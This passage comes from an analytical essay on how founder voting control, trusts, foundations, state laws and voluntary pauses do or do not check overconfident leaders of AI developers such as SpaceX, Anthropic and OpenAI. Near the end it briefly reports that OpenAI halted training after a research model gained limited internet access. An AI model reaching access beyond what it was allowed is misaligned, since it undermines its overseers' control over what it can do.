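SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also gives the Class B holders the right to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. On a board of nine, they would choose five. Musk could therefore sell enough shares to lose his overall voting majority and still choose most of the board, as long as he kept most of the Class B votes.

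Some of his votes come from shares he will earn only if he meets goals such as launching powerful data centers into space. Performance shares are supposed to tie an executive's reward to results, but he can already vote these. The law professor Ann Lipton told The Texas Lawbook that Musk had managed to "hack" the usual rules for how companies are organized.

SpaceX does not plan to keep a majority of independent directors. The stock exchange allows this because Musk controls more than half the votes. The company also warned investors that some directors may work for Musk's other businesses or sit on their boards. Such directors may know the technology well, but they have little reason to question Musk because several of their positions depend on him.

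Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in the xAI purchase, as he had when xAI bought the social network X in 2025. In an ordinary acquisition, the two sides bargain over the price, and the buyer's directors can refuse to pay too much. When one person controls both sides, a single mistaken valuation can affect both. Musk might have sincerely overrated xAI, had a personal reason to favor a high price, or valued it correctly. The structure of the deal does not show which, and these explanations would also be hard to distinguish with the usual studies of acquisitions.

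### Limits on suing SpaceX

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. According to Fortune (2026), the new rules make it harder to propose resolutions, campaign against directors or offer to buy out other shareholders. SpaceX also barred anyone with less than 3% of the shares from bringing a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking in April, a 3% stake would have cost about $52 billion.

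SpaceX shareholders must take many disputes to private arbitration, a practice that American regulators had long opposed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) explains that they have also given up class actions and jury trials, whether a case goes to arbitration or to court. An investor who lost $5,000 because of a misleading statement would have to pursue the claim alone, and would usually spend more than they could recover.

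These restrictions may not last. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* called them untested and expected a court challenge. They also warned that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. But until a court rules, shareholders have little chance of punishing an overconfident statement through a lawsuit.

### OpenAI's failed dismissal

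Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had no special voting rights to protect him in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its six-member board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. The board dismissed him on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

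Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's employees had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but their pressure reversed it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman a job leading a new AI research group and made clear that OpenAI's staff could join him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares. Investors also pressed for Altman's return.

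Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible. The directors could keep their legal authority, but they risked governing a company with almost no staff while its research continued elsewhere under the same leader. They had also explained little of their reasoning in public, which made it harder to win over employees who might have shared their concerns.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm found that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concerns about OpenAI's product safety, finances or pace of work. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had dismissed him without a full inquiry or a chance to respond, and had not expected this to destabilize the company.

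These findings do not show whether the directors were right. Employees and investors may have corrected a hasty decision, or they may have overpowered a board that had good reason to distrust what it was told. If the chief executive had not been fully candid, the directors also faced the information problem that Adams and Ferreira described.

The case shows that removing special voting shares might not be enough to make a founder accountable, although it was not a test of overconfidence. A leader without votes can still be hard to dismiss if employees and business partners are willing to follow them. Staff could also restrain a founder by threatening to leave over a reckless plan, though at OpenAI they used this power to protect the chief executive.

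### What a controlling founder takes away

The table compares a company without a controlling founder with the two whose founders can outvote everyone else.

| Check | No controlling founder | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The board can dismiss the chief executive | The founder can replace directors who try | Only Class B holders, mainly the founder, can do it |
| Veto | Directors can refuse a plan | Directors can refuse but risk their seats | Same, and the founder chooses most directors even without an overall majority |
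| Independent information | Independent directors can question managers and hire advisers | Some independent directors, whom the founder elects | No plan for an independent majority |
| Takeover threat | A buyer can appeal to shareholders | The founder must agree | The founder must agree |
| Lawsuits | Class actions and derivative suits | Both | No class actions; derivative suits need a 3% stake |

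Losing the power to dismiss a founder matters most if the founder keeps making the same mistake, since dismissal usually comes too late to prevent the first one. OpenAI's experience suggests that the power is less useful than it seems when a company depends heavily on one person. SpaceX told investors that it is "highly dependent" on Musk, and Meta's committee thought Zuckerberg's presence was crucial, so directors at either company might hesitate to dismiss the founder even if they could.

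Directors who cannot veto a plan can still ask awkward questions or resign publicly, but an overconfident founder might find it easier to dismiss a resignation as disloyalty than to accept it as a warning. There is better evidence for a veto, from Kolasinski and Li's comparison of strong and weak boards. However, part of the effect they found may have come from which chief executives the boards hired, and that part would not apply to a founder, whom the board did not hire.

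A board will find it hard to use its other powers well without independent information. A founder can appoint directors who understand AI, but Kraft and colleagues found little benefit from expertise when the board lacked power. Expert directors at a controlled company may notice that a plan is unsound but have no way to stop it.

Of the checks lost at these two companies, the threat of a takeover probably matters least. Few buyers could afford a company worth more than $1 trillion, and competition authorities might block those that could. The threat matters more at smaller AI developers.

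Lawsuits rarely stop a plan in advance, but overconfident chief executives seemed to change their behavior after a first class action. Investors in SpaceX have lost this source of compensation and one of the few penalties a founder might learn from.

Investors and lenders can still put pressure on a founder by refusing to provide money, and talented employees can do so by leaving. They are least likely to do this during a boom, when many of them share the founder's optimism.

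### Shareholders' losses and harm to the public

Nearly all the evidence on boards and overconfidence concerns losses to shareholders. An AI developer's mistake could also harm people who own no shares, for example if criminals used its model to attack hospitals. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so even well-informed directors who acted purely in shareholders' interests could accept too much risk to the public.

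Suppose releasing a model has a 95% chance of earning shareholders $10 billion and a 5% chance of costing them $20 billion and the public $500 billion. On average, shareholders would gain $8.5 billion, but shareholders and the public combined would lose $16.5 billion. A board that judged the risk perfectly but considered only shareholders would approve the release. An overconfident chief executive with the same priorities would also approve it, so correcting the overconfidence would not change the decision.

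Correcting a chief executive's estimate of the risk would matter a great deal if he or she cared about the public. Such a person, putting the chance of disaster at 1%, would expect a total gain of $4.7 billion and go ahead with the release in good faith. If directors persuaded them the chance was really 5%, the release would look like a serious mistake. Better judgment therefore protects the public only if the people deciding take public harm into account.

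The evidence also comes from decisions that companies make repeatedly, such as acquisitions. Researchers could compare thousands of them, and an executive who overpaid for one could learn from it. A developer may face only a few decisions about whether to release or keep training a dangerous system, and an irreversible error would leave no chance to do better. Personal losses and lawsuits, which seemed to make some chief executives more careful, would come too late to prevent such an error.

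A moderate improvement is also less reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic. If a strong board cut the yearly chance of an irreversible mistake from 3% to 2%, the chance of at least one over ten years would fall from 26% to 18%. That reduction would be worth having, but the remaining risk would be much more worrying than the risk left after a company avoided a third of its bad acquisitions.

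An imperfect veto is more valuable, however, when the potential harm is severe. In the earlier veto example, the board had to be right more than two thirds of the time when bad projects cost 10. If they cost 180, the threshold falls to 10%, because refusing almost everything would be better than approving everything. Delaying a system also sacrifices less than refusing it outright if the company can release it after more tests.

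Giving outside shareholders more power would not necessarily bring this caution, because investors who want a say in how a company is run may not want it to move more slowly. At Meta, they strongly supported equal voting rights in May 2026, but by the estimates above only a third supported a report on the oversight of AI data use, and about a fifth supported an assessment of chatbots' data protection. In 2024 they had given more support to a report on AI misinformation, and some may have thought the later proposals badly designed.

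Competition can add to the pressure. According to Rijo, Meta's committee wanted to raise capital before rivals used up the money investors were willing to put in. A company that has taken hundreds of billions of dollars from investors will find it harder to explain why it is delaying a profitable product. If all shares carry equal votes, impatient shareholders could replace directors who supported a delay. A controlling founder could ignore them and wait, which is the best safety argument for founder control. But the argument depends on the founder recognizing the danger, and an overconfident founder is likely to miss it.

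## Partial substitutes: trusts, foundations, laws and audits

A company whose founders control the votes can still give someone else power over the founders, and governments can impose checks too. Whether such an arrangement would restrain an overconfident chief executive depends partly on which lost check it replaces, who can use it and whether the founders can undo it. It also matters whether anyone has used it against a chief executive's wishes, because a legal power can fail in practice, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

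### Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, completed its initial public offering on November 20, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, describes an unusual form of founder control in which the seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single "Class F" share. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. That percentage stays the same however much stock Anthropic issues, so the founders can raise money without the loss of voting power that worried Zuckerberg.

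Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company between them. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so together they now own roughly 10%. With ten-vote shares like Meta's, a 2% stake would carry only 17% of the votes, and they would need about 49 votes per share to keep control. A large stake seems to do little to prevent honest mistakes, so the pledge matters less for overconfidence than for self-dealing.

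No single founder controls the Class F share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would therefore need the support of three of the other six founders to control its vote. One of the six is his sister Daniela, the company's president. Meta and SpaceX lack this check. It would be weakest if the founders all made the same mistake, which could well happen because they started the company together out of a shared view of AI.

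The Class F share has no expiry date. It disappears once the number of founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, that would take about 22 years on average, or about 11 years if the chance were 10%.

Even then, other shareholders would gain power slowly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Anthropic did ask existing investors to approve the founders' voting control before the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

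### The trust that elects most directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, chooses most of Anthropic's board. It has up to five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. As first planned, the trust would choose one of five directors, then two and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It now elects and can remove four of seven, through a "Class T" share that has no other general voting rights. The founders' share determines who fills the other three seats.

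A majority of directors can refuse a plan or dismiss a chief executive, so the trust is the closest replacement at any AI developer for the two main checks that founder control removes. But the trustees can use these powers only through the directors they elect. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Trustees who thought a release was reckless would have to persuade their directors or replace them with people who might vote differently, and Anthropic might release the model before they could do so.

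The trustees get some information of their own because Anthropic must notify them before certain major actions. Examples include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis of the charter in force before the offering. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), republished from The Wall Street Journal, goes further, saying the trust can stop company decisions. But Stokel-Walker notes that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model.

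The trust has also been slow to fill its seats. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, including both Amodeis, so for about five months the trust's directors could not outvote the others. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Such a conflict would presumably have kept him from breaking a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not have removed him.

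### How independent the trustees are

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust's arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article about the final prospectus, the existing trustees, rather than management, appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The Class T share never expires, and under the earlier charter nobody could convert it into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. A director whom the trust elects therefore has less to fear from the founders than a Meta director has from Zuckerberg.

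The trustees' independence also has weaknesses. The founders helped select the first trustees, and because trustees choose their own successors, they may keep choosing people with a similar outlook. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

Management also learns of new trustees before they are appointed, because the trustees must first notify the board's nominating committee, where Daniela Amodei sits. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust elects most of the board. The notice gives management a chance to object, but not a veto. Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval.

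The trustees may not know enough about AI to recognize a mistaken plan. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the economist Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees could make up for any lack of expertise by electing directors with technical knowledge or hiring advisers. Kraft and colleagues' finding that powerful boards without expertise did poorly suggests that they should.

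Financial pressure can also influence trustees who have no money at stake. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected Anthropic's public offering to put more pressure on the structure. The company had about $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Trustees who wanted to delay a profitable model would have to consider whether the company could still pay its bills.

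Outsiders can't easily check the trust's terms, either. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an article written before the offering, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. In October 2026, loops was still asking for the trust agreement. Access to the agreement matters more than usual because a purpose trust like this one has no beneficiaries who can sue careless trustees, as an ordinary trust does. Enforcement depends instead on whom the agreement or the law authorizes to act.

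### Who can overrule the guardians

Anthropic's trust has no public record of overruling a chief executive, so the best evidence about such bodies comes from elsewhere. In a paper described in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School found only three companies that had let guardians of a social mission override investors: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

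When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of its Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, though other news may have contributed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. It later spun off its ice cream business.

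These directors acted against the wishes of the people running the parent company, but they lost. Fried argued that OpenAI's directors also got the opposite of what they wanted in 2023, because Altman stayed while they and several safety researchers left. Neither case was a clear test of overconfidence, but both suggest that guardians need allies who will support them after they act.

Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. He expected trustees to push the company in their preferred direction but to back off if investors strongly objected. He thought this threat would keep the trustees from doing anything extreme, making investors more willing to fund the company.

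Fried made that argument in June 2026, before the prospectus appeared. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Anthropic has created "Class E" shares for employees other than the founders, which carry votes on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the people the trust oversees can together overrule it. Investors might use such a power to stop trustees from wasting their money, but founders could also use it to defend a mistaken plan that they sincerely believed in. The employees would then have the deciding vote, and at OpenAI the employees sided with their chief executive against the board.

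The threat of being overruled also makes the trust's record hard to interpret. Trustees who expect to lose a fight may avoid starting one, so years without open conflict could mean they agreed with management or that they gave way.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The foundation owns 26% of the equity and can appoint and remove every director. Bracy and Aguilar (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that this power comes from a special share. The foundation could therefore sell its entire stake and still control the board.

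But nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board. If the company's directors approved a reckless plan, the power to dismiss them would lie mostly with the same people, who would have no new information and would have to admit their own mistake. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Only two of the foundation's directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, does not sit on the company's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's only as an observer.

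The committee has the clearest power over AI releases at either company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt a release even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. The power to halt releases matters if an overconfident chief executive makes an honest mistake and helps set the thresholds too loosely, because a committee that could only enforce them would have no grounds to object.

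An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but a release doesn't have to wait for its approval. Suppose the committee would recognize 80% of dangerous models if it examined them closely, but has time to examine only half of all releases. It would stop 40% of the dangerous models. If every release needed a close examination and the committee's approval, it would stop 80%, but safe models would also have to wait.

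Altman does not control enough votes to undo these arrangements, but he may have influence in other ways. Gioino reports that Altman selected the current board, and Fried thought its members were no more constrained than the directors of 2023. Fried also predicted that OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

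The attorneys general are still an unusual check, because they do not depend on OpenAI for their jobs or information. California approved the restructuring on the condition that the foundation keep operating as a genuine nonprofit, and according to Bracy, the attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. OpenAI's charter gives the foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions" but does not define them, so management and the foundation could disagree about whether a release is one. The committee does not appear to have publicly blocked any release that Altman wanted.

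Both companies' status as public benefit corporations adds little by itself. Their directors must balance profit against the public interest, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and a court is unlikely to punish a sincere attempt that turned out badly.

### Limits in a company's charter

Most companies with controlling founders have no trust or foundation. They can limit the founder's votes in the charter, preferably before going public, because the founder may be able to block such limits afterward.

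| Device | Lost check it restores | What triggers it | How a founder could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit on special votes | Dismissal and shareholder votes, after a set date | The date | By winning an extension, easily if the special votes count |
| Minimum ownership rule | The same, once the founder's stake is small enough | The founder's sales or gifts of shares | By selling only non-voting shares, if these do not count toward the minimum |
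| Votes reserved to outside shareholders | A veto over the decisions listed | A proposal for a listed decision | By choosing a plan that is not on the list |
| Special committee of directors | Bargaining and a veto over a particular deal | Usually a founder's conflict of interest | By abandoning the deal, or replacing the directors later |

There is more evidence on time limits than on the other devices. The valuation studies suggest that the benefits of special votes fade after several years. A more direct comparison comes from *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), a speech by Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies with and without time limits had similar valuations soon after listing, but seven or more years later those without limits traded at a significant discount.

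Founders who accept a time limit may already be more open to criticism, so the limit may not have caused all of that difference. None of these studies measured overconfidence. A seven-year limit also takes effect late for an AI developer. If SpaceX had adopted one when it listed in June 2026, Musk could have kept his special votes until 2033, long enough to build many generations of models.

A minimum ownership rule works best against founders who want control without bearing the losses. Such a rule would quickly affect Anthropic's founders. If the Class F share lapsed when their combined stake fell below 5%, they would lose that share after giving away about half of their current holdings. Penalizing founders for donating to charity seems perverse, but the rule would also ensure that their control eventually ended.

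Votes reserved to outside shareholders give them a veto, but only over decisions that the charter's drafters anticipated. A charter can easily require such a vote for acquisitions above a certain size. A workable rule for training runs or model releases is much harder to write, and shareholders would be poorly placed to judge either. The votes at Meta also suggest that outside shareholders care more about equal voting rights than about oversight of AI.

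The best evidence that any of these devices changed a founder's plans comes from Meta, where a special committee won limits on how Zuckerberg could sell his new non-voting shares. But a founder who only wants the company to spend its own money on a bold plan does not need a special committee.

### Delaware's 2025 law

Delaware's Senate Bill 21, enacted in March 2025, gave founders less reason to accept several of these checks at once. Previously, a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder got the courts' most lenient review only if both an independent committee and a majority of the outside shareholders approved it. Now either approval is enough, unless the controller is buying out the other shareholders, so founders can rely on a committee and avoid an outside vote they might lose.

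The law also protects controlling shareholders from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. An overconfident founder's mistakes are usually careless. Delaware courts rarely punished honest mistakes even before the law passed, so it matters less for overconfidence than for self-dealing, but lawsuits are now even less likely to correct a founder's judgment.

Later rulings have favored controllers too. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored a large Tesla pay package for Musk that a lower court had cancelled, holding that cancellation was the wrong remedy. In 2026 it upheld Senate Bill 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The pending suit over Meta's non-voting shares will show how closely judges still examine a committee's independence.

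### Disclosure and the power to stop

Governments can impose duties that founders cannot vote away. As of December 2026, the American rules for developers of the most advanced AI mainly concern disclosure and auditing. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law. The federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports its deadlines.

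| Rule | Timing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year |
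| White House accord (voluntary) | By December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor |

These rules partly substitute for the independent information that a founder's board may lack. They do not substitute for a veto, because none of them requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model. A regulator can act if a company breaks its reporting duties, but a chief executive who publishes a framework, follows it and sincerely underestimates the danger may not have broken any rule.

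The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A public accusation of breaking a safety law would probably worry the company more than the fine.

Audits could reveal more than published frameworks because an outsider examines what the company does. How much they reveal about overconfidence depends on what the auditor is asked to check. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework will approve a company that carefully carried out a bad plan. To find an honest mistake, the auditor would have to question the framework's assumptions, for example by testing the model independently and comparing the results with management's forecast.

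Who hires the auditor and who receives the report also matter. Listed companies' financial auditors answer to independent directors, but the accord leaves the hiring of auditors to its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). Minimum standards for the signatories' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. If management chooses the auditor and reads the report first, a founder can explain away unwelcome findings before anyone else sees them. Company leaders can also abandon a voluntary commitment, though doing so publicly would be embarrassing.

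Information is most useful to people who can act on it. A critical audit could give Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee the evidence they need to intervene. At SpaceX, it would mostly inform people whom Musk can outvote, although lenders and customers might react to it.

European regulators have a stronger power. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026, to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A founder's voting shares give no control over the Commission's decisions. But restricting sales in Europe would not stop a company from training a model or using it internally, and the Commission had not publicly used this power against a leading developer by early December.

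### Employees and whistleblowers

Staff often learn about a mistaken plan before any regulator does. California's law protects employees responsible for safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They don't have to show that the company broke the law, so they can report a danger that comes from an honest mistake. The founder cannot remove this protection, but it only helps employees share information. Someone else must decide to act, and may have trouble telling a well-founded warning from an ordinary disagreement between experts.

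Employees can also act together. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. A chief executive who ignored a large share of these employees would risk losing people who are very hard to replace.

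This pressure worked quickly at OpenAI in 2023, but in the chief executive's favor. Employees would probably find it harder to organize a protest against a reckless release. They might disagree about the risk, many would own shares that could gain value if the release succeeded, and a rival that offered them jobs might be planning something just as dangerous.

A public listing could make employees more independent, since they could eventually sell their shares and afford to leave. But the most worried employees may leave first, and the company would then lose its best internal critics. Formal votes, like those attached to Anthropic's Class E shares, could give employees influence without requiring them to resign. However, the votes cover only limited matters, and no public dispute has yet tested them.

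### Pauses that management chooses

Developers have also stopped work themselves. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, reported that on August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

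These pauses show that management was willing to accept some delay after a visible problem. They are a check on management only if someone else can start or extend one. An overconfident executive is least likely to pause when it matters most, because he or she does not see the danger. Suppose a company's policy is to stop work whenever it believes the chance of a disaster is above 3%. If the true chance is 5% but the chief executive sincerely estimates 1%, work will continue and the policy will appear to have been followed. The speed of the system doesn't help, because someone still has to give the order.

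OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. As in Tetlock and Kim's accountability experiment, the benefit probably depends on timing. A safety case could improve management's thinking if researchers begin it before anyone has promised a launch date. If they write it to support a decision already made, they could end up only collecting arguments for that decision.

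Such reviews become a check when the reviewers can withhold approval and management cannot easily replace them. OpenAI already has a committee that can halt a release, so it could require the committee to approve the safety case before releasing its most powerful models. It could also let the committee decide when to end a pause. Anthropic could ask its trust's directors to do the same.

Competition makes such promises harder to keep. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company accepts embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will carry out the other parts of its proposal for pacing AI development only if the rest of the industry joins in. A company may reasonably think that stopping alone would only help a less careful rival. An overconfident chief executive would find this argument especially persuasive, because he or she would be sure that the company's own models were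 safer.
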